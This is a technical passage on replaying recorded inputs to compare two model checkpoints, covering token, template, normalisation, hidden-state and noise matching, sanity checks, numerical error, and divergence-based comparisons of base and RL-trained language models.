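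More training runs improve the estimate of the training method's effect more than extra data from the same run does. Suppose the internal part varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the standard error within one pair is 0.007. A single pair then estimates the method's effect with a standard error of 0.031. Ten times as many agent runs would reduce this only to 0.030, while five training runs from the same starting checkpoint would reduce it to 0.014. Repeating the training is expensive for a large model, and it is unnecessary for a developer who only wants to know whether the probe still works on the checkpoint about to be released.

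## Recording and replaying inputs so that both models receive the same thing

Error margins account for chance variation between runs and tasks, but not for mistakes in the replay. If the second checkpoint gets a slightly different prompt, or the software loads the wrong weights, the resulting error is counted in the internal part of the difference. The error may well be present at every step, in which case more runs would narrow the error margins without correcting the result.

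### What has to match

| Item | What to store | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash (a short fingerprint) of the files that acted | Software loads another checkpoint after the run |
| Text | Token identifiers and the position where each message starts | Encoding the saved text again gives different tokens |
| Chat template and system prompt | The finished token sequence and the template version | The template inserts today's date |
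| Truncation | The tokens that remained after any cut | The second checkpoint has a shorter limit |
| Images | The raw frame without lossy compression, and the processed array | A random crop differs between the two passes |
| Normalisation | Each checkpoint's own means and standard deviations | One checkpoint gets numbers scaled for the other |
| Action history | The executed actions and the moments of decision | The second checkpoint's own proposals enter its history |
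| Memory | Every input since the start of the run | The researcher copies the acting policy's hidden state |
| Random noise | The random numbers themselves | The same seed gives the two models different numbers |
| Numerical settings | Inference software, number format, batch size | Live scores from one model meet replayed scores from the other |

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a numeric identifier. Saving only the text, without the token identifiers, is risky because the same text can be split in more than one way. Suppose the acting policy generated "unhappy" as "un" followed by "happy", but the tokenizer encodes the word as a single token when it processes the saved transcript. The replayed sequence is then one token shorter, every later position shifts by one, and a probe meant to read the last token of a command reads the token after it.

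The chat template causes similar trouble. It is the code that turns a list of messages into one token sequence, with markers showing where each turn begins and whose it is. Some templates insert the current date, and some remove a model's reasoning from earlier turns. A prompt rebuilt from saved messages can therefore differ from the one the agent received, especially if the newer checkpoint comes with a newer template.

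Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, which tests whether a coding agent's activations can be used to predict that a run will fail. Their transcripts include the exact token IDs the model received, so they fed those back in instead of reconstructing the template.

Their hardware could also hold the activations of only about 16,000 tokens, so they left out longer runs instead of truncating them. If they had truncated them, how much of a run the model saw would have depended on the run's final length, which nobody knows while an agent is still working. Leaving out the longer runs reduced the number of tasks with both successful and failed attempts from 203 to 142 for one of their two models, and the results provide little evidence about very long runs. In a comparison of checkpoints,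 the same limit has to apply to both, even if one could handle longer runs.

The action history must contain the acting policy's commands and none of the second checkpoint's discarded proposals. Many robot policies produce a chunk of several actions at once and take a new camera image only when the chunk is finished, so the second checkpoint should run only when the acting policy does, not at every camera frame.

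### Raw observations and each model's own preprocessing

Code usually resizes the camera image and rescales the robot's joint angles before they reach the network. "The same input" can therefore mean either the same raw observation, which each model preprocesses with its own code, or the same array of numbers passed to the network. If both checkpoints use the same preprocessing, the two meanings are equivalent.

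If the two checkpoints normalize inputs with different statistics, feeding both networks the same normalized array can be badly wrong. Suppose a joint is at 1.2 radians. Checkpoint A subtracts a mean of 1.0 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.2, so its network receives 1.0. Checkpoint B was trained on newer data with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its network should receive 0.25. If B's network receives A's value of 1.0 instead, it responds as if the joint were at 1.5 radians.

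For most purposes, both checkpoints should receive the same raw observation and each should keep the statistics it was trained with, as in the common-state audit of control policies described earlier. The internal part then includes the changes in both preprocessing and weights. Some RL software keeps updating these statistics as data comes in, and the researcher has to switch this off, or the replay will alter the second checkpoint. A normalised action of 0.5 may be a different movement for each checkpoint, so the researcher should convert both actions to physical units before subtracting.

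### When the tokenizers differ

Successive checkpoints of one model normally share a tokenizer, but developers sometimes add tokens in later training, for example to mark a tool call. The earlier checkpoint may accept the new token's identifier without an error even though it was never trained on that token, so the same sequence of identifiers can be meaningful to one model and not the other. It is better to replace the marker with ordinary text that both models can process, though the inputs then no longer exactly match what the acting policy received.

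If the two models use different tokenizers, only the sequence of characters can be identical. Researchers can still compare activations where both tokenizations have a boundary, such as at the end of each command. Averages per token are not comparable, so a fair comparison uses sums of log probabilities over the same stretch of text. Suppose one model gives "configuration" a probability of 0.20 as a single token, while the other gives "config" 0.25 and then "uration" 0.90. The mean token probabilities are 0.20 and 0.575, but the second model's probability for the whole word with this tokenization is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. Even the sums are slightly imprecise, because they omit the probabilities of other token sequences that could also produce the word.

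### Models that carry a memory

An ordinary transformer has no memory apart from its input. To save time, inference software caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, but it can always recompute them from the tokens. The second checkpoint needs its own cache, computed with its own weights.

A recurrent model keeps a hidden state *h* and updates it at every step, *h*ₜ = *F*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), so its current state depends on every earlier input and on the weights that processed it. To compare two such models, the researcher has to start both from the same initial state and run each through the whole input sequence, not just one captured step, so that each computes its own *h*.

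Copying the acting policy's stored hidden state into the second checkpoint and computing only the step of interest can misstate the difference between the models. For example, let the state be a single number, with *h*ₜ = 0.5*h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ for checkpoint A and *h*ₜ = 0.9*h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ for checkpoint B, and let the input always be 1. After many steps, A's state settles at 2 and B's at 10. If B receives A's state of 2, its next state is 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8. The models then appear to differ by 0.8 instead of 8, because copying removes the difference that built up over the earlier steps. In a real network, copying could also exaggerate the difference, since A's weights may encode information in the state differently from B's.

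Rebuilding the state takes time, and a long recording may be incomplete. As a compromise, the researcher can start B partway through the recording and discard the readouts from its first steps, called the burn-in. In the example, the influence of a wrong starting state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, so it takes 44 steps to fall below 1%. For a real model, the researcher can start from two different states and count the steps until the readouts agree.

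A transcript of a language model's tokens can also omit part of what the model received. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models that combine each new token with the top-layer activation from the previous position, which they call latent feedback. A stored transcript contains the tokens but not those activations, so another model that reads it has to compute its own, one position at a time. Wang and colleagues discuss reusing the activations of the model that wrote the text, and note that this introduces bias whenever the two models' activations differ. They suggest it only as a possible approach for RL and did not test it. It would be a particularly poor choice for comparing checkpoints, because the difference between their activations is what the comparison is meant to measure.

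A faster way to reconstruct a model's own states is to process all positions in parallel, then repeat this, each time using the activations from the previous pass shifted by one position. In a test on four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the original keys with a relative error of 1.17% and the values with 1.22%. Four passes reduced these errors to 1.08% and 1.09%, and using up to 32 passes hardly helped. Parallel passes may therefore be a workable substitute for the slow reconstruction, although the test only covered short texts and a model reading its own output.

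### Matched noise for generated actions

Many robot policies generate actions by diffusion or by the related method of flow matching. They start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several steps, guided by the camera image and the instruction. The same policy therefore gives a different action each time it sees the same image, unless it starts from the same random numbers. Writing ε for these numbers, the paired difference becomes

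*d*ₜ = *r*(B, *x*ₜ, ε) − *r*(A, *x*ₜ, ε),

with the same ε on both sides.

Suppose A moves the gripper by 0.10 + 0.05ε metres and B by 0.12 + 0.05ε, where ε is a standard normal random number. If both models use the same ε, every draw gives the true difference of 0.02 metres. If each model draws its own ε, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.071 metres, and reducing the standard error to 0.005 metres takes 200 draws at the same image.

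Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of replay in *Encoded but Not in Control* to study how robot policies respond to language. They recorded a policy's inputs at each decision during one successful run, then generated actions again with altered instructions, without executing them. They held fixed the observations, the robot's state, any history or cache, the generation noise and the schedule of denoising steps. The schedule matters because the four policies they examined take either 4 or 10 denoising steps per action, and a different number of steps can produce a different action from the same noise. Actions changed most when a random sentence replaced the instruction, and less when only the object's name changed. Their comparison used the same weights throughout, but comparing checkpoints would only require keeping the instruction fixed and swapping the weights.

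The RL method in *RoboFFT* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more likely a recorded action is under the new policy checkpoint than under the old one. It adds noise to the action, measures each policy's error in removing that noise, and subtracts one error from the other. Both policies receive the same noise levels and random perturbations, which the researchers say helps to stabilise training.

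In a separate analysis, they took the states from one successful run of a simulated assembly task and sampled actions at those states from the policy before and after RL. During grasping, transport and alignment, the RL-trained policy's actions varied less and received higher value estimates from a separately trained network. Shared noise matters less in this paired comparison of distributions, because estimating the spread of a policy's actions takes many draws anyway.

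Matched noise can mislead when the question is whether two models have different distributions of actions. For example, one policy might pass an obstacle on the left when ε is negative and on the right when it is positive, while its successor does the reverse. Both go left half the time, but with matched noise they disagree on every draw. A researcher who finds large differences with matched noise should therefore also compare the overall distribution of actions from each model.

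Storing the random numbers is safer than storing the seed that produced them. Some samplers draw new noise at every denoising step, and if one checkpoint makes a single extra draw, all its later numbers will differ from the other checkpoint's.

### Checks before the comparison

The researcher can test the replay in four stages, beginning with the test that has the most predictable result.

1. **Identity test.** With the same checkpoint on both sides, the difference should be zero, or as small as rounding allows. Crosscoder studies have a counterpart in which a base model is compared with itself. This test finds random numbers that don't match, layers that are off by one and sides that load different weights. It can't find a mistake that affects both sides equally, such as a missing system prompt.
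2. **Live against replayed.** While the acting policy works, save a few of its activations, or at least the probability it gave to each token it wrote. Then replay its inputs and compare. A missing system prompt would show up here, because the live run had one.
3. **Teacher-forced accuracy.** Count how often a model's most probable next token is the one in the recording. If the acting policy always chose its most probable token, the figure should be close to 100%. If it sampled at temperature 1 from its full distribution, the figure should be close to the average probability of its top choice, so 85% is right if that average is 0.85. The second checkpoint has no live run to compare with, which makes this test especially useful for it. Its accuracy may be lower, but a value near zero suggests damaged weights or the wrong tokenizer.
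4. **Positive and negative controls.** Give the analysis a case where it must find something and one where there is nothing to find. For a probe, the first could be a feature that contains the answer, and the second could be random numbers or shuffled labels. For a paired difference, one can add a small vector to the second checkpoint's activations that should raise its probe score by 0.05, and check that the analysis reports 0.05.

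### A measured gap that came mostly from reloading

Han and Qu (2026), in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, show how much the first check can matter. They studied World Machine, a time-series model that keeps a table of hidden states during training, with 128 numbers for each position in each sequence. Training updates the table after every pass through the data. In later use there is no table, so the model builds its states step by step, starting from zeros. Han and Qu asked whether these states agree with those in the table.

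At first, the rebuilt states did not seem to agree well with the table. The two came from different weights, because the training software reloaded the checkpoint with the best validation score after the last pass had written the table. The software normally discards the last weights, so Han and Qu saved them before the reload and rebuilt the states with those as well.

| Distance between the table and the rebuilt states | First training run | Second training run |
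|---|---|---|
| Distributions, reloaded checkpoint | 0.03438 | 0.03759 |
| Distributions, matching checkpoint | 0.00313 | 0.00361 |
| Item by item, reloaded checkpoint | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Item by item, matching checkpoint | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The upper two rows give the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that the values in one collection would have to move to match the distribution of the other. Using the matching checkpoint reduced it by 91% in one run and 90% in the other. The lower two rows give the root-mean-square error between corresponding states, which fell by only 62%. The Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on which item a value belongs to, so it stays the same if two items exchange their values. A paired comparison should therefore use the root-mean-square error, 38% of which remains.

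Han and Qu's version of an identity test checks the first position after the start, where the table and the rebuilt states must agree if the weights are the same. In the two runs, the distance between them was about 0.000006 and 0.000005 with the matching weights. With the reloaded weights it was 0.103 and 0.113, roughly 20,000 times as much, so an error of this kind is easy to detect if someone checks for it.

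Probe accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch, because the researchers fitted a new probe each time and it could adapt to whatever states it received. In the first run, a linear probe fitted to the table explained 90.8% of the variance in the quantity the model had learned to predict. Probes fitted to the rebuilt states explained 90.4% with the reloaded checkpoint and 90.8% with the matching one. In the second run, all three figures were between 87.6% and 87.8%.

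The evidence comes from two training runs on one synthetic benchmark, with prediction errors 36% and 27% higher than the published model's. Other projects may have much smaller reload effects, or none. The gap that remained with matching weights was far too large to be rounding error, and its cause is unknown.

### Careful replay of agents that fail

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran similar checks before interpreting their probes. They used teacher-forced accuracy to check that the model had loaded properly, and they compared their scoring code with an independent implementation. Their positive control, a feature that contained the outcome, scored perfectly, while random noise and shuffled labels scored near chance. They did not use a second checkpoint, since each model processed its own runs.

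The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 being chance. Earlier studies had reported values between 0.85 and 0.94 for predictors of agent failure, but these mostly compared runs of different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all twenty runs, without using anything specific to an individual run. Within either task, every run gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

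In their collections of agent runs, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall figure were between different tasks or different agents. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, probes on activations from the first ten turns had an average AUROC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of about 0.554, so a strong early signal is unlikely, but the study could have missed a weak one. Probes on the same activations identified the code repository and the length of the transcript almost perfectly, so a broken probe is not a plausible explanation for the weak result.

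If the data mix many tasks, good probe accuracy on both checkpoints is a weak check, because both probes may only be detecting which task the input comes from. The controls should be at the same level as the claim, so if the claim is about what distinguishes one run from another, the researcher should shuffle labels within tasks.

One published predictor scored 0.630 when it read the first quarter of each run, but only 0.566 when it read a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. A quarter of a longer run is longer, so the predictor could infer the run's final length, which alone scored 0.614. In a paired comparison, choosing steps from the first quarter of each trajectory leaks the same information, and using fixed step numbers avoids this.

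Early failures may also become harder to predict as agents improve. Across 17 models in one collection, predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour did worse for more capable models. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, and the models differ in many ways. Still, if a failure probe does worse on a trained agent's own runs than on its predecessor's, the reason may be that the failures have become less predictable rather than that the activations have lost information.

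Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated how good a monitor would have to be for early stopping to save enough computation to solve more tasks. For one of the agents, the monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 or 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

### How large a difference must be to exceed numerical noise

Even a perfect record of the inputs doesn't guarantee identical activations. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit format common for language models, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and the total is 258. Real systems often keep more digits while they add, which reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

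The order of operations depends on the inference software, the type of processor and the batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together. It also depends on whether the model generates text token by token, as the acting policy does, or processes a finished transcript in parallel, as in a replay. A company may serve its model in a more compressed number format than the one it saved the checkpoint in.

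Wang and colleagues measured how parallel reading affected their latent-feedback model. Even when they supplied the exact hidden states recorded during generation, so that nothing had to be reconstructed, the keys differed from the originals by 0.99% and the values by 0.95%. Most of the error of about 1.1% after four passes was therefore numerical. With three passes, the most probable next token was the same at 99.88% of positions, or all but about two of some 1,700. One changed token can lead an agent to take different actions in a live run, but it does little damage in a replay because the next input is already fixed.

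The effect of a 1% activation error on a probe's score depends on the error's direction. If an activation *z* changes by 1% of its length, the score *w·z + b* can change by at most 0.01 × |*w*| × |*z*|, where the bars denote length. When |*w*| × |*z*| is 5, this maximum is 0.05, as large as the whole internal part on A's inputs in the worked example. The change reaches the maximum only if the error points exactly along *w*. If the error has a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical change is √4,096 = 64 times smaller, or about 0.0008. Rounding errors may not have random directions, so it is better to measure their effect on the score directly.

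The second check provides the data to calculate the error *e*ₜ, which is the acting policy's replayed score minus its live score at step *t*. Suppose these errors have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.01. To support a claim about a single step, the difference between checkpoints should be larger than nearly all of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, 99% of them are smaller than 0.026 in size, so a difference of 0.02 at one step could easily be numerical error.

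Averaging over 2,000 steps shrinks the random part of the error to about 0.0002 if it is independent from step to step, but leaves the mean error at 0.002. An average difference of 0.05 is therefore well above this error, while one of 0.003 is not, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

The researcher can avoid much of this error by replaying the recorded inputs through both models, including the one that acted, with the same software, number format and batch size. The live scores then serve only as a check. Some noise will remain because rounding affects the two sets of weights differently. The researcher can measure this noise by repeating the replay with another batch size. If a difference between the checkpoints changes by a large fraction of its size between the two replays, it is too small to interpret.

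## Comparing the outputs of two models on text that one of them wrote

The easiest thing to measure in a language model is its next-token distribution, the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Comparing two models' distributions at every position of a response that one of them wrote requires no probe or labelled examples, and a 1,000-token response gives 1,000 comparisons.

Lin and colleagues used an early form of the method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They let chat-tuned models write answers and checked how highly the untuned base model ranked each token. Most tokens were also the base model's top-ranked token, and many of the exceptions were stylistic. But a token's rank can stay the same when its probability changes a lot. If tuning raises the probability from 0.51 to 0.95, the token ranks first both times. *Sparse but Critical* compares the models' probability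 distributions instead of ranks, and studies RL on mathematics problems instead of chat tuning. It also tests whether the differences matter by swapping tokens between the models.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To turn two distributions into one number, the researchers use the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) · ln[*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)],

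where *v* goes over all tokens. KL is zero for identical distributions and infinite if *Q* rules out a token that *P* allows. JS avoids the infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

JS(*P*,*Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*).

The result does not depend on the order of the models. It lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

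Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) while the other gives (0.9, 0.1). The average is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence from this average is 0.087 nats for the first model and 0.116 nats for the second, and JS is the mean of these two values, about 0.10 nats.

The models generated text with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.7 and discards the rest. For most of the published figures, the researchers truncated the distributions in the same way before comparing them, so that the divergence reflects what the models would sample. In the example, this turns (0.9, 0.1) into (1, 0) and leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, and JS rises to 0.22. Truncation can also hide a difference. If one model gives a token 0.72 and the other gives it 0.98, both distributions become (1, 0) and JS falls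 from 0.08 to zero. Some of the zeros in the results must come from this. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and still found that large differences were rare.

### Where RL changed the predictions

The main base model in *Sparse but Critical* is Qwen2.5-32B. The paper compares it with two successors trained by RL on problems whose answers software can check. Both training methods sample several solutions to a problem, reward the correct ones relative to the group, and limit how far one update can move a token's probability. The first successor, SimpleRL, was trained under tighter constraints than the second, DAPO, which had a looser limit on probability increases and no penalty for moving away from the base model. Each successor wrote 32 solutions to every problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems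 a year.

On AIME 2024, the divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The paper gives no cut-off for "near zero". The two percentages also come from different texts, because each successor was compared with the base model on solutions that the successor wrote. The gap between the percentages therefore reflects differences in both weights and inputs, which the four-cell design would separate.

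On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, where the model picks an approach. It fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied a lot around this pattern, with isolated peaks throughout.

At most positions with little divergence, the models were already certain, as with the digits of a calculation. With DAPO, large divergences occurred at both certain and uncertain positions, so training sometimes changed a confident prediction. With SimpleRL, large divergences occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain. Divergence was hard to predict from the token alone. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the great majority of its occurrences had low divergence.

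Even where the models differed by more than 0.1 nats, the RL model's most likely token was rarely improbable under the base model. It was among the base model's three most likely tokens in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, it had a probability below 0.01 under the base model in only about 5% of these cases.

The researchers also followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, through its DAPO training. They ran the intermediate checkpoints on the final checkpoint's solutions. The divergence grew throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already large.

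### Supervised fine-tuning as a contrast

The same measurement gave a different result for a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another developer's model. This version's predictions differed from the base model's at many more positions, and the divergence was elevated throughout the response instead of mainly at the start.

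The fine-tuned model wrote the text for its own comparison, a weakness the researchers partly acknowledge. Its solutions may be less familiar to the base model, which would make the base model more uncertain on them regardless of how fine-tuning changed the other model's weights. Running the base, RL and fine-tuned models on one shared set of solutions would show how much of the contrast remains.

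A comparison of weights, which uses no text, makes it more plausible that supervised fine-tuning changes predictions more widely than RL does. The team trained models by each method with the same amount of data and number of steps, then measured the total absolute change in the weights relative to their total size. Fine-tuning changed the 32-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as much as RL did, and the 7-billion-parameter model 6.9 times as much. However, a small change in weights could still affect predictions at many positions.

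### Swapping tokens while a response is being written

A rare difference may be unimportant or may decide whether the solution is correct. To find out, the researchers have the two models write together, which they call cross-sampling. One model writes by default. Before each token, both models read the text so far, and if their distributions differ by more than a threshold, the other model supplies the token. The default model then continues from the altered text. The researchers can also limit the number of swaps, after which the default model finishes alone.

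In the forward direction, the base model writes and the RL model supplies the replacement tokens. In the reverse direction, the models switch roles. The table gives the average number of tokens that had to be replaced for the writer to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

| Test and RL method | Default writer | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without → with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% → over 25% |
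| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL | 29 (5%) | 25.52% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% → over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 (6.47%) | 5% → over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL | 181 (9.89%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

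These counts leave out swaps in which the other model drew the same token as the writer. In the top row, there were 75 swaps per response, and 38 of them changed the token.

Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, and some were near-synonyms of the originals. In a test with DAPO on AIME 2024, accuracy improved only slowly when the researchers chose positions at random instead of by divergence. The high-divergence positions therefore seem to include most of the ones that affect accuracy.

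The forward result is informative because the mixture recovers the RL model's accuracy even with a threshold high enough to leave over 90% of tokens unchanged. Recovering that accuracy with a low threshold is partly built into the method. At a threshold of zero, the RL model would supply the token wherever the two distributions differ, so the mixture would behave exactly like the RL model. The result does not show that the base model could solve these problems if someone helped it a few times, because the RL model has to read every position to determine where help is needed.

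The paper shows that, if the rule uses KL instead of JS, the KL divergence between the mixture's and the RL model's distributions over whole responses is at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens without a swap. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such tokens, this bound is 27 nats, which is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The evidence that the remaining differences matter little therefore comes from experiments.

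The rows are also not fully comparable with each other, because the thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. On AIME 2025, the mixture with SimpleRL scored above 14%, compared with 12.71% for SimpleRL alone. The researchers suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the RL model's errors. But a difference of 1.3 percentage points on 30 problems is only about 0.4 of a problem, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

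### Why agreement on one text can mislead

The swaps show that a lot can depend on a few positions, which makes an average over positions hard to interpret. Suppose a problem has two possible methods, and one token determines which is used. The RL model picks the good method 90% of the time and the base model picks it 10% of the time. After that token, the two models make identical predictions for another 999 tokens. JS is 0.37 nats at the first position and zero at all the others, so the mean is 0.0004 nats and the models agree perfectly at 99.9% of positions. If only the good method leads to the right answer, the RL model is still correct nine times as often as the base model.

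Adding up the differences is more informative than averaging them. As *Sparse but Critical* proves, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is a sum over positions:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₜ E_P [ KL(*p*ₜ‖*q*ₜ) ].

Here *P* and *Q* are the distributions over whole responses, *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the next-token distributions at position *t*, and E_P is the expectation over text written by the first model. In the example the sum is 1.76 nats, all from one token.

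*Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to calculate an upper limit on how different the models' texts can become by a given position. It measures the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of texts. This distance is at most the square root of half the accumulated KL. In the example, the limit is 0.94 and the true distance is 0.8. If two checkpoints differ by an average of only 0.002 nats per token, the limit is 0.32 after 100 tokens and reaches 1 after 1,000, where it is no longer informative because the distance can never exceed 1. The distance itself never shrinks as the text gets longer.

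Summing over the text does not remove the mismatch in every replay, where the second model processes another model's words as if it had written them. For example, at the last line of a correct AIME solution, the base model may give the correct answer a high probability because the derivation is already in its context, even though it solves only about 8% of the 2024 problems on its own.

### The same model with and without its opening words

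In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of how much a few supplied words can determine. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 4B Instruct, to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names. As "Alice", it answers school science questions and refuses questions about reading passages. As "Bob", it does the opposite. Each response starts with the name, so the name determines whether the model then answers or refuses the question.

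The model answered 72.9% of the science questions correctly when the researchers supplied the name Alice, and 36.5% when it wrote the whole response itself. The second figure is about what one would expect if the model chose each name half the time. The researchers then applied RL that rewarded correct answers on the reading questions only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 17.2% to 34.3%, the same as before RL with the name Bob supplied. Accuracy on the science questions fell to 0.0% when the model wrote the whole response itself.

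If RL changed only the choice of name, the checkpoints from before and after RL would agree on every token that follows "I am Alice", including the correct answer. A researcher who compared them on such text could conclude that RL had not changed their science answers. Barzdukas and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy after RL when the name is supplied, so we cannot tell whether the model kept its ability to answer as Alice.

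Their experiments also show that a token's probability and the text a model writes can change by different amounts. In the main version of the experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter model, RL raised the probability of the name Alice from about one half to one. This should have roughly doubled accuracy on the rewarded questions, but accuracy rose only from 40% to 63%, because the researchers generated the answers at temperature zero. That setting always selects the most probable token, so a name with a probability of 0.52 appears every time. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, which samples tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy did double, from 30% to 60%. Comparisons of token probabilities with generated text should therefore use temperature 1 and no truncation, or apply the same sampling rule to both.

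### Swapping the writer

One remedy is to let the second model write as well and repeat the comparison on its text. A divergence already compares two models, so this gives two averages, one for each writer, instead of the four cells for a probe score. JS at a given position has the same value whichever model comes first, but its average still depends on which model wrote the text.

If the two averages are similar, they depend little on which model wrote the text. If the divergence is much higher on the second model's text, the original comparison underrepresented the situations where the models differ most, which is the usual limitation of replaying only one model's text. In the example with two methods, suppose that after choosing the bad method, the base model makes mistakes that the RL model would not. Only 10% of the RL model's solutions contain the text that follows that choice, compared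 with 90% of the base model's.

There is an exact way to combine texts from both writers. *Sparse but Critical* derives it for the JS divergence between distributions over whole responses. Each model writes half of the texts. At each position, one computes the probability α that the first model wrote the text so far, which follows from the token probabilities that the replay already provides. The position then contributes

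α KL(*p*‖*m*) + (1 − α) KL(*q*‖*m*), with *m* = α*p* + (1 − α)*q*,

and the sum of the average contributions is the divergence between whole responses. When α is one half, this is the ordinary JS. When the text already makes it 90% certain who wrote it, the contribution can't exceed 0.33 nats, because much of the difference has been counted at earlier positions. The total never exceeds 0.693, so for long responses it may only show that the two models are easy to tell apart. The separate averages remain useful for locating the differences.

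The swap experiments give weak evidence that the choice of text matters in practice. On SimpleRL's own AIME 2024 solutions, fewer than 2% of positions had more than a near-zero divergence. But in the reverse swaps on the same problems, the models differed by more than 0.05 nats at at least 8.3% of positions in an average response. The models may disagree more often once the text contains tokens from both. However, the two percentages are computed differently. The 8.3% is an average over responses, so short responses count as much as long ones, and "near zero" could include values above 0.05 nats.

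### Comparing only at the first turn or after tool outputs

At the first token of a run, both models have only the task in their context, so comparing them there is fair, but it covers just one token. From the second token onwards, the second model has text from the first model in its context. To compare the whole first turn, a researcher can sample it several times from each model and compare the resulting commands, for example by counting how often each agent begins by running the tests. This requires no environment, since nothing has to execute the commands.

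For later turns, one can limit the comparison to points where a tool's output has just ended and the agent is about to respond. The second model then doesn't have to continue another model's half-finished sentence, and both models react to text that neither of them wrote. This removes the most immediate mismatch, but the earlier commands are still in the context, and the output itself is a response to one of them. If the acting agent has just opened a configuration file, the second checkpoint reads the contents of a file that it might have ignored. By Yang and colleagues' argument, the mismatch from all earlier turns remains and tends to grow during the run.

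A run of 40 steps has only 40 points where a command starts, and the first token of a command may reveal little about how the models differ. If every command starts with the same formatting marker, the models will agree on that token almost perfectly. It is more useful to let both models write a complete command at each point and compare the two sets of commands.

### Continuing from a recorded prefix

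The second model can also take over partway through the recorded response and write the rest. This shows what follows from its own choices, which having it read a finished text cannot show. Only the text up to the takeover is needed for written mathematics, but the repair agent's live environment would also have to be restored to that step.

Yang and colleagues call a version of this relay inference. An earlier checkpoint of a mathematics model writes the first half of a solution, and the final checkpoint completes it. They compared this with having the final checkpoint write whole solutions alone. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. The relay was consistently better on the harder benchmarks with eight or more attempts, but neither method was consistently better with fewer.

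The same model finishes the solution in both cases, so the gain comes from the first half of the text. The relay varies the inputs and keeps the model fixed, so its result is a trajectory effect in the four-cell design. It suggests that the final checkpoint can still complete some solutions that it rarely starts. The result also depends on the number of attempts. If the advantage appears only at eight or more, the earlier checkpoint may provide more varied beginnings without being better on any single attempt. To measure the change in the model instead, a researcher would fix the prefix and have each checkpoint continue it many times.

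A model that continues another model's text still doesn't behave quite as it normally would. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on continuations of rollouts whose first 70% came from an earlier checkpoint. The entropy of the model's predictions peaked near the point where it took over. In ordinary training, where the model wrote the whole response, entropy fell steadily from start to finish. The researchers interpret the peak as a sign that several continuations were still plausible at that point, but it could also mean that the borrowed text was unfamiliar to the model.

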